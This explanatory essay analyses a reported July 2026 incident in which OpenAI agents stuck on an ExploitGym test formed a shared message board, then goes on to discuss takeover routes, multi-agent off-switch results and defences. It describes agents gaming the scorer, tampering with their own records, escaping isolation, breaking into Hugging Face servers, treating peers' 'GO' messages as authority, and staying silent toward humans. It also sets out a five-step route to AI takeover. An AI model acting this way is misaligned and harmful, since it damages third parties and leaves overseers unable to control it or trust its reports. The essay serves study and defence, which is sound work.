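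One team at OpenAI noticed the messages in late May. On June 27, staff linked an alarm to agents using the store as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase all the messages, and testing resumed on July 7. The people in charge of the response did not realise how significant the messages were.

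### From a plea for help to a message board

On the evening of July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to use had no effect on the rest of the program. It had noticed other agents' activity in the rebuilt store, so it left a message there asking for ideas. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task.

Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one newcomer wrote in its notes. The board grew quickly because many agents were stuck for similar reasons and searched the same store for a way out. More agents arrived on July 10 and 11, when new batches started. But if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 percent of the agents ever used the board.

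By METR's count, most of the agents' messages shared information or ideas (about 37,000) or asked questions or made requests (about 19,000). Only about 3,800 were explicit attempts to coordinate, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait. The agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files, which they had to cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces because each message could hold so little.

### Days of work for nothing

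The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved, although those tasks make up only 22 percent of the test. This means the board was used mainly by agents that were unlikely to succeed honestly.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the group had a cheat that worked for any task. Any agent could then have submitted its flag and passed.

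But some agents had read in the research paper that introduced ExploitGym that a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw. They concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify cheats. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents had trouble discovering their mistake because submitting an answer normally ended a run, so an agent that passed could not tell the others.

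Agents that had seen their own calculated flag described themselves as "poisoned" because they wrongly thought the scorer would find the flag in their records and fail them, even if they later solved the task properly. Agents on the board spent much of their effort trying to make a cheated answer look honest. They got past their isolation and tampered with some records of their own actions, but by July 13 they had not found a general way to fool the nonexistent check.

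The same search led agents to attack Hugging Face, because they hoped its systems held records of earlier tests that would show how the scoring worked. On July 10 one agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and early the next day it got into the company's systems. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. The share of these agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. Agents eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, but they found nothing that helped with the scoring.

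At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found out because other agents were by then attacking its own systems. An alarm on July 19 led staff to the agents' activity, which they connected to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed publicly on July 21. The message board became known in early August, when OpenAI employees described it, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board*.

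### A successor with a larger budget

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for the board founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, so it posted a file with its findings and unfinished projects. The successor thanked it and began assigning tasks because it thought too many agents were duplicating each other's work.

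Over the next two days, the successor sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. METR estimates that while the successor was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board, with its share falling from around 20 percent on July 9 to about 5 percent by July 11. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

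The successor gave out a tenth of the assignments, which is a lot of influence for one agent among hundreds. But the rest came from elsewhere, and the successor could not punish an agent that ignored it. It also played only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face. The first agent to run commands on the company's servers became one of several leading coordinators of that attack.

*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes the hierarchy as based on merit. This seems right for the attack but fits the successor less well, because the successor's main qualification at first was that it could run for longer than the founder.

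### Holds, vetoes and mailboxes

The agents invented rules as they needed them. An agent could "own" a file or project, which meant others should not change it without asking. Agents used HOLD to ask everyone to wait, GO to allow them to continue, and VETO to block a proposal. None of these words had any technical force, so they worked only if agents chose to respect them.

In one episode, the rules worked well, much as they might in a well-run office. A team had prepared a shared file that only the agent that owned it was allowed to replace. The file disappeared, and the owner did not answer. A second agent had a backup but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, uploaded the backup. When the owner returned, it thanked the second agent for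 taking over and said it would hold off making changes itself.

Other conventions spread slowly. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, because the main list had become too long to read comfortably. It told the other agents about the mailbox, but none ever used it. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first attempt. It tried to write to a third agent's mailbox, found that there wasn't one, and posted on the main board as usual. About eight hours after that, another agent opened a mailbox, and within minutes a different agent copied it. The copied mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

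The board had no logins, so anyone could post under any name. On July 13, an agent confused two names, posted as somebody else and accidentally set off an action. Agents then began to sign important messages. Each signing agent kept a secret key and published a matching public one. It used the secret key to produce a unique code for each message, and anyone could use the public key to check that the code matched. This proved that two messages came from holders of the same key, but not who the holder was. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

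Some conventions continued after the agents that started them were gone. After July 13, a later group rediscovered the board, which still contained the old messages, and started signing its own. A group's habits can continue even if none of its instances survive, as long as its notes remain.

### Agents that risked their own task

Agents also gave up their own chances so that the others, whom they often called "the collective", could get information. An agent could not normally see what happened when the scorer examined its answer, because its run had ended by then. But it could arrange for a message to reach the board afterwards, where another agent could read it. Only a group could do such an experiment, and the agent that took the risk got nothing out of it.

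The first attempts, on July 9, mostly produced false alarms, and the agents responsible apologised to the board. The successor later revived the project and appointed owners, who recruited agents near the end of their budgets. Early on July 11, after a dozen or so agents had offered help or corrections, one volunteer's message revealed part of how the scoring started but did not mention the check the agents feared.

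Other experiments were riskier. When agents noticed that their environments sometimes restarted for no clear reason, one volunteered to try to cause a restart and report the result, but it never reported back. Over the next ten minutes the others expressed growing worry, then warned everyone not to repeat the test. In another case, a coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video game term for irreversible death, which here meant that the volunteer would almost certainly fail its task.

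Most of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were running out of budget or believed they were already disqualified. Their behaviour was therefore less like the selfless obedience of a hive than it looks. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for the group, but gave in after others urged it on, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

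Another agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter reminded the agent that it was poisoned and said that the results would "save hundreds". The agent wrote that its gut was against the test, but that fairness required it to go through with it. It would probably not have needed so much persuading if it and the recruiter had been parts of one mind.

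The agent that first thought of reporting back from the scorer did not carry out its own version of the experiment. Minutes before submitting its answer, it estimated that the experiment was more likely to spoil its result than improve it, so it deleted the preparations, in this case putting its own task ahead of the collective.

Even so, the agents were more generous than one would expect from narrow self-interest. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any agents using others' work without contributing, a problem that human volunteer projects rarely avoid.

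### Ignored holds and overwritten work

OpenAI wrote that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and there is plenty of evidence for this. During the attack, one agent complained that another group's programs were filling a shared channel every few minutes and blocking its team's work. "They ignored our pause requests", it told the board. In a different project, an agent wrote that many other agents were breaking a hold and had probably overloaded the queue, but that it would keep waiting.

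Another agent had put a hold on some shared code, then found that a different agent had changed it anyway. The job it was about to start would have run the wrong program. It couldn't tell whether the other agent was careless or malicious, and it hurried to restore its own version and post a veto.

The veto was sometimes only a formality. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, but it waited only about 40 seconds. Most of the others were busy and would not have looked at the board in time. Nobody replied, and the agent took the silence as permission.

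Signatures had a similar weakness. One agent considered whether to check a message's signature, decided that the message looked genuine, and acted on it. It then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation.

The board could also spread mistakes. After two waves of restarts, one agent predicted a third after a similar interval. Its warning led some others to hurry their plans, but the next wave came much later than predicted. Agents had earlier blamed the restarts on a shortage of memory, but dropped that explanation when others reported restarts while memory was plentiful. So the group could correct a mistake when members had evidence against it. They had no such evidence against their false belief about the scoring, which persisted.

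The group achieved some things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability could not have done, however long it ran. But METR says it is hard to know how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The thousand-agent organisation achieved less than one agent would have by submitting the flag on the first evening.

### Agents that refused, and agents that asked permission

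A few agents stayed out of the attack. One saw on the board that others were breaking into Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another identified the account behind the malicious uploads and decided to avoid it. OpenAI also reports that agents sometimes took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

Agents could also object to one tactic while accepting worse ones. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving something away) and asked the board to consent or veto. The veto came from an agent with the same name as the one that had found the login details for the attack, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent seems to have objected more to deceiving a person than to breaking into a company.

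Far more often, the group weakened an agent's doubts. One agent had paused because it recognised it had no permission to run its code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead, although the sender had no more authority than it did. Another agent admitted that the attack was outside the task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

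METR searched about 1,300 records for agents that thought of telling a person what was going on. It found between three and six, but none did. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to contact anyone, though they didn't look for one. A few raised the alarm on the message board instead.

This bears on whether a conspiracy of AI agents could stay secret. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.25 percent chance of informing a person, the chance that none would do so is

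0.9975^1,200 ≈ 5%.

The silence therefore suggests that each agent's chance of informing was probably below 0.25 percent. At that rate, a group of 300,000 like the one in *AI 2027* could still contain hundreds of informers. As in that scenario, the estimate fails if the copies do not decide independently. If a board persuades one agent that its peers are the proper authority, it may persuade nearly all the others too.

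### Where the habit of cooperating came from

OpenAI trains its models to split some tasks among several agents, which communicate through an official tool. The company believes that the models learned from this that working with other agents is generally useful, and so cooperated without authorisation where no such tool was available. In training, an agent would leave a note in some shared system, often just as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find the note and realise that it was not alone. If the two then did better on their tasks, the training reinforced whatever they had done.

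OpenAI's review of past training supports this account. In one run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, so it may have learned that the software store was a good place to exchange messages.

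Still, OpenAI has not published an experiment that compares this model with an otherwise identical one that never trained in teams. Even without team training, any capable agent that is stuck has a reason to read a board full of useful answers. The training explanation is more convincing for why agents left the first notes, before there was a board to find, and why they helped strangers with unrelated tasks.

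Other habits from training mattered too. The internal model rarely gave up, and agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board. OpenAI found that during training the model had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings for shortcuts, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. These habits made an agent with an impossible task and a large budget likely to explore its surroundings eventually.

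The agents' tendency to break out in July also depended heavily on their instructions, so it was not a fixed property of the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the agents had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers' agents. A few sentences of instructions also changed how groups with identical weights behaved in Riedl's guessing game.

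### Six days to read a thousand long records

The independent investigation had serious limits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They covered events only up to July 13, which leaves out the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Most of what they report about May and June comes from OpenAI. They could not run the internal model because the company had restricted access to it.

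The investigators began with about 80 records that OpenAI had selected, and soon had 285. When they traced messages back to their authors, they realised that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI later supplied about 1,200 records chosen by a simple search. In a final check of 100 random messages, they found the exact action that produced each of 93, and the likely author of about six more. They estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

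Nobody could read all this in six days, because many of the records ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to do most of the reading. These AI analysts made errors, overlooked data and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One played down a deceptive act because the other agents on the board had approved it. METR warns that the analysts may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The analysts could also have lied, although METR noticed no sign of it.

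The most vivid stories therefore deserve some caution, especially those the investigators could not check by hand. The basic numbers are more reliable because they come from the messages themselves, but they still depend on programs that sorted the messages imperfectly.

OpenAI removed some figures from METR's report, including the sizes of the agents' budgets, and limited direct quotations from the agents' notes to thirty. METR says the company removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of computing from OpenAI for the analysis. Platformer points out that the law did not require OpenAI to make this much public.

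### The swarm against the six claims

**The agents only partly shared a goal.** Each wanted to pass its own task, but a universal cheat would have helped nearly all of them, so their interests coincided for a few days. When METR had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. A few agents also traded favours, each offering to look after the other's files in return for the same, which a single mind would have no need to do.

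The agents had separate memories. The board was a shared notebook, and an agent knew only what it had read there. The founder never knew that other agents had started a different board about five hours before its own. It also seems to have thought that the others had discovered messaging by themselves, when many were responding to its plea. After a restart returned one agent to an earlier state, it found messages on the board that it had evidently written but could not remember.

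The agents often understood messages so short that the investigators could make little sense of them, perhaps because writer and reader were copies of the same model with similar tasks. Shared weights gave them a common background that a human crowd lacks, which made the notebook more useful, but they still had to write things down.

Central command was weak. Several agents acted as coordinators, and the successor was the most prominent for a time, but none could make the others obey. All eleven leading coordinators of the attack had stopped by early July 12, and activity then fell sharply. Because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, the fall is only weak evidence that the swarm depended on its leaders.

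The agents did not always obey. Some broke holds, refused to join or changed their minds. Yet more than 90 percent of the established members joined the attack within hours, which was hardly better for Hugging Face than an attack by agents under orders. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR had classified, only a quarter were following an assignment or a division of labour. Most of them joined because it seemed useful and everyone else was doing it.

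**The agents did not awaken suddenly.** Their cooperation developed over two months, from a request for a missing file to a board with its own rules. They did know things about themselves that helped them plan: they were taking a test, their budgets were limited and their runs would end. But they knew all this as soon as they had read their instructions and looked around. They expressed excitement at finding one another, but that isn't reliable evidence of whether they felt anything. The nearest thing to a sudden change was the rush to join the attack on July 11, which followed a technical discovery.

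Neither investigation describes agents whose goal was to hurt people. When agents tried to deceive, they nearly always targeted the automatic scorer or a security check, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from humans. The agents attacked Hugging Face because it seemed to have something they were trying to get. This is closest to the opening section's machine that harms people because its goal takes no account of them. But many of these agents did consider the harm, wrote that the attack was wrong or outside their task, and carried on.

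## How the July 2026 incident was read, and what it says about the danger

When OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its AI models had broken into Hugging Face, the public did not yet know how many agents were involved. The message board became public about two weeks later. The first reports described the escape of a single system, and the name "Skynet Day", which Kellman and Bahr give as shorthand for July 22, comes from that account. They recalled scenes in *Aliens* and *Jurassic Park* in which the monsters learn to use a lift or open a door. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

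Kellman and Bahr wrote that the Skynet of the films is not at hand. They quote James Cameron as saying, in a 2024 video, that "the Skynet problem" is real. In a 2023 interview he called the weaponization of AI the biggest danger, because people would be unable to de-escalate. Neither remark is about OpenAI's agents, which had no weapons. Cameron's worry is closer to Andrew Critch's "flash war" between automatic warning systems, and the July incident is little evidence for or against the risk of such a war.

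By September the press had turned to a different film, *The Matrix*. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026) compares a swarm of agents to its "hordes of digital extras". The comparison correctly describes many agents rather than one machine, but extras follow a director, and the July agents had only coordinators whom the others could ignore.

### A tribe instead of a swarm

Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents behaved like a tribe. A tribe shares a common stock of knowledge, whereas each member of a swarm reacts to its neighbours, as ants follow a scent. Morris traces this shared knowledge to three human instincts. People copy their peers, which creates norms. They imitate those with prestige, which creates ideals worth sacrificing for. They also keep up traditions, which creates institutions that outlast their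 founders. Morris sees all of this in the agents' commands, their risky experiments for the group and their signed messages.

Much of the record supports Morris. The agents read a common board instead of reacting only to their neighbours, and a later group started signing after it found the old messages. There is less evidence of prestige. The best-known coordinator owed much of its influence to a large budget, and most of the agents that "sacrificed" themselves had little left to lose. Morris also writes that the agents became aware of themselves as a community and rewrote the record to make their past look good. They did write about "the collective", but they tampered with records to fool an automatic scorer, which is a much narrower aim than gaining a good reputation.

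Morris is struck that the agents went through the same steps as early humans, only far faster. But the agents may have reused human institutions instead of evolving their own. Their models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which covers how software teams put work on hold and veto changes every day.

The distinction between a swarm and a tribe matters in practice. Morris points out that a swarm has no leader to remove, but that a few compromised members can lead the rest into disaster. A tribe that checks identities should be harder to mislead. The July agents were somewhere in between, since they invented signatures but sometimes acted without checking them.

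### The case for calling it malware

Some critics think that talk of swarms and tribes makes a badly run computer system sound more impressive than it is. In Stewartson (2026), *"Swarms of Rogue Agents" Means MALWARE*, a veteran software manager describes thousands of instances of one program trying to force a solution to a problem that people had set. He says he would have fired the managers responsible and shut the product down. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, Moody (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful way of making software sound human, though he takes the incidents seriously.

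Specialists have made similar points. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack negligence.

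The charge of negligence is well founded. OpenAI staff had weeks of warning signs and did not grasp what the agents were doing. The company had also deliberately turned off monitoring systems for these tests, according to William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on the risks of interacting AI systems.

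The rest of the malware reading is less convincing. The author of ordinary malware decides what it will attack, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face. Brute force is also a poor description, because the agents held back a cheat that would have worked. An engineer could predict what they would do next only by knowing what they wrongly believed about the scorer. Misra's claim is half right, because OpenAI trained its models to work together but did not train them to break into companies.

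OpenAI's engineering also can't explain similar behaviour elsewhere. Anderson describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, pressured the volunteer maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code. Instances of the model from separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories. Moody lists another case, in which OpenAI agents turned an old German-language wiki into a message board and impersonated one of its administrators. Late in September, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number includes any step an outside evaluator would consider problematic, so most of the incidents may be minor.

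In response to the reports, the US congressman Ted Lieu went to the opposite extreme and wrote that the companies' core AI model was "depraved". Stewartson rightly objects that this turns software into a demon. Lieu's description also fits badly with how much the agents' tendency to break out depended on their instructions and software.

Even if bad engineering caused the incident, there may still be reason to fear the agents themselves. Companies under pressure will go on making mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends on what the agents being contained are inclined to do.

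### Cotra's route to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares July with the reward hacking of six months before, when a single agent might edit the test of its own program. Measured from there, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was giving her personal opinion, and after readers asked what she meant, she added an explanation. The route she has in mind runs through an AI company:

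1. A group of agents finds a way to keep running inside the company without permission. Cotra calls this a rogue deployment.
2. The group weakens the systems that are supposed to detect and remove it.
3. The company builds more capable models. The group draws them in and tries to make them loyal to it.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the group controls how it develops AI.
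5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, and the group can seize hard power.

Cotra forecasts that the most advanced agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, by the end of February 2027. It is too early to check whether she is right. She doesn't say that a group of agents could take over an army in that time, so the obvious objection that none could doesn't count against her forecast.

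Her percentage measures distance, and it is easy to mistake for a probability. Suppose that a group has completed the first step and that each of the other four has an even chance of following from the one before. The chance of a takeover is then

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%.

The number is only an illustration, and Cotra could answer that the later steps get easier once a group controls the monitoring. But someone can accept that agents have made a lot of progress and still think a takeover is unlikely.

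The July agents' actions look like crude versions of the first two steps of the route. They kept unauthorised channels open inside OpenAI for weeks, and they came back after losing their first board. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, counts three successive groups. He considers the last, which attacked OpenAI's own systems, even more worrying than the one that attacked Hugging Face. The independent investigation did not cover this last group. Agents had also disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the records that Cotra and her colleagues examined.

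There was also an accidental version of the third. OpenAI was training models while the first board was active, so a new model could learn habits from the agents already using the board. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a round-up of reactions, calls this a feedback loop of misaligned behaviour. Nothing suggests that the agents planned it.

The agents had no reason to go further, because they were trying to pass a test and a pass ended the run. A group of agents trying to control a company would need a goal that lasted for months and a strong motive to hide from people. These agents mostly hid from a scorer, and they attacked so noisily that an alarm exposed them. Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky. But she argues that the models of early 2026 would have seemed as far from July's behaviour as July's agents seem from controlling a company,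 and that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could be enough.

That depends on whether the jump came from the models or from the circumstances. The July agents had impossible tasks, unusual persistence, few safeguards and a shared store that nobody was watching closely. If these conditions explain most of the change, a company can remove them, and the trend may not continue with the next model. But the trend will probably continue if the change came mostly from training for teamwork and persistence, because customers want agents that work together and don't give up.

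Cotra also worries that people may not get such a clear warning again. The headline quotation from her interview, Patel (2026), *Ajeya Cotra*, is that July "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Later groups of agents may hide better, and companies may patch over the evidence. The round-up mentioned above says it was lucky that the agents attacked an outside company, because otherwise the public would never have learned about the failures inside OpenAI.

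Writers who already expected a takeover saw the July incident as a step towards it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) subtitle their review of the year "One Year Closer" and describe agents that "anointed leaders". The phrase "anointed leaders" is too strong, because the group's most active coordinator gave out only about a tenth of the assignments.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, and that this might be only six to twelve months away. ABC News reports that some experts find the idea far-fetched because the internet is so divided. But agents would not need to control every computer to cause a great deal of trouble. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

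### Three ways for many agents to do harm

None of these routes requires a shared mind, and most damage by groups of agents may not require a takeover either. Seventeen months before the incident, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures of such groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The categories depend on the agents' objectives and on whether people want the agents to cooperate.

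Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had both make way for an emergency vehicle. Drivers were to pull over to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian ones. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards, even though each had become a better driver by its own country's standards.

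Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for others. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. All the agents would do better in the long run if they held back, but when one takes too much, the others tend to take more as well. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. Those models are old now, but understanding the problem better doesn't remove the temptation to take more.

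Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. From 2017, many German petrol stations let software set their prices based on past prices, information about competitors and the weather. Profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. A station that had earned 8 cents on each litre would now earn a little over 10, at its customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to one another and learned to keep prices high. The stations' owners didn't have to plan it, and the programs were much simpler than today's agents.

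The July incident was mainly collusion, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI wanted each to work alone. They also miscoordinated when they overwrote one another's files. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. But they think conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing their own interests, or shared interests that people don't want them to pursue. If they are right, the July agents' clumsiness is little reassurance about more capable agents.

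### Why agents that accept correction may resist it together

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a company can't always avoid all this by making sure each agent is safe before it meets the others. They study corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. If it is unsure whether its action would do good, it has a reason to wait, because the person can stop a bad action and allow a good one.

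In a simple example from an earlier version of the paper, two countries each use an AI system to defend against cyberattacks, and both systems detect a threat to the undersea cables that carry internet traffic. Each pair of numbers in Agrawal and colleagues' table of results gives the benefit to system A, then the benefit to system B.

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
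| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 from waiting and 4 from acting, so a test of A alone would show that it defers to people. B would pass the same test. If both wait, each gets 6, the best result in the table, because their governments can agree on a joint response. But if A expects B to act, it gets 2 from waiting and 3 from acting. The same is true for B, so once each expects the other to act, neither has a reason to wait.

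A little algebra gives the point at which trust breaks down. Suppose A thinks that B will act with probability q and will otherwise wait. A can expect

3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q from acting, and 2q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 4q from waiting.

Acting is better for a system if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will act too (q > 2/3). Two systems that each defer to people can therefore both ignore them, without malice or secret agreement, because each expects the other to.

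The published version has an example in which both agents work for the same firm. Each manages an advertising campaign, and both want the firm to make money, but each expects its own campaign to earn a profit and the other's to lose money. A human manager knows the true figures but sometimes chooses badly. On its own, the first agent prefers to wait for the manager's decision, by 0.49 to 0.48. When the other agent is also waiting, the first prefers to launch, by 0.41 to 0.39, because the manager might decide to run only the other campaign. The second agent then does better by launching too, so the only stable outcome is that both override the manager.

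Agrawal and colleagues also found a case in which safety does carry over. If the value of both actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, agents that defer alone will also defer as a group, however many there are. The trouble is that a small departure from this can be enough to break it. In their main model, an agent prefers to wait only if

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β,

where μ is the benefit it expects from its action, σ measures how unsure it is, and β measures how erratically the person decides. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects a benefit of 0.4 will wait. Now suppose that the two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first expects 0.55 from joining in, which is over the limit, so it no longer waits.

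These results apply to agents that calculate their advantage precisely, which today's language models often don't do. The July agents instead lost their caution by treating messages from other agents as permission. Anderson mentions research by Shen and colleagues which found that organisations of AI agents often behave less ethically than the same model does alone. This gives the general conclusion some experimental support, even if real agents behave this way for different reasons from those in the proof.

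A group of agents can likewise have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. In 2025 a hacking group used many Claude agents for espionage, and the safeguards treated the separate pieces of work as harmless. Anderson concludes that AI companies have to test and monitor whole groups, which they rarely do. He found hardly any such tests in the documents they publish about their new models.

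### Whether swarms become more ambitious

Anderson also claims that unauthorised swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so it has more reason to start or join a group. A member that picks up a more ambitious goal has more reason to win over the others, so such goals should spread within the group. And when people shut groups down, those that survive or return will be the most persistent and best hidden.

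Anderson admits that the July incident offers mixed evidence. Agents did look for one another after getting stuck, as his argument predicts. But they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and passing a test is a modest goal. In the week that the independent investigation covered, the group thought of ever more elaborate ways to get past the scorer but showed no drift towards larger aims.

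Anderson's argument about survival also has a gap. A new board appeared soon after OpenAI erased the old one, but this doesn't show that a goal had survived. OpenAI had given new agents the same impossible tasks and the same shared store, which may have been enough to produce another board. Anderson expects the effect to grow as agents become more capable, since only the hardest goals will then leave them stuck. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether ambitious goals spread between agents more easily than modest ones.

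### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Before the incident, experts did not put groups of agents at the top of their list of AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

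The five risks that the experts judged most severe for the years to 2030 were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them, nor were they among the five that experts most often chose when asked for their three greatest concerns.

The experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The ranking therefore doesn't mean that the experts thought groups of agents were safe. The top five risks were also nearly tied, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

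The survey's categories also overlap, so a respondent worried about a cyberattack by a thousand cooperating agents might have put it under dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks, misaligned AI or multi-agent failures. Because the survey took place more than six months before July 2026, it can't show how the incident changed expert opinion.

### What each picture implies for protection

Guarding against many agents takes more kinds of protection than guarding against a single machine mind would. For a single mind, the plan would be to find the machine, watch it and be ready to shut it off, which is simple though not necessarily easy.

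| | One machine mind | Many agents |
|---|---|---|
| What to switch off | The central system | The agents, and any shared notes or channels that could restart the group |
| What to watch | One system's plans | Messages, shared resources and the combined effect of many small actions |
| Whom to trust | Everything loyal to people | Agents with a known identity and a limited set of permissions |
| Who is responsible | The owner of the machine | Everyone who runs an agent or a system that the agents share |

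Some public statements after the incident described a response suited to a single machine mind. According to a reporter's notes in *AI #179 Part 2*, from the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists in Congress that the company had permanently deactivated the rogue model. This was sensible, because nearly all the agents in the attack ran that model. But the rest ran a model that OpenAI sells to the public, and the conditions that brought the agents together were not part of either model.

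An off switch still works on a group of agents if one company runs all of them. When an outside process ended many of the July agents' runs at once, the attack slowed sharply. The main problem that week was that people didn't know there was anything to stop. The switch becomes much less useful once agents run on computers that their developer doesn't control. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told ABC News that in such a case there might be "no one to turn you off", because those hosting the agent might not know what it was.

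Separation means that agents which don't need to work together share as little as possible. After July, engineers who treat the parts of a test as isolated from each other should also check what those parts share, such as a software store. Separation also limits useful work, because the same shared notebook that lets agents cheat would let them finish a proof or find a bug.

Clear identities let people and agents find out who sent a message and on whose authority. No signature could have given one of the July agents the right to approve an attack, so a useful identity would link an agent to a responsible person or company and to a list of things the agent is allowed to do.

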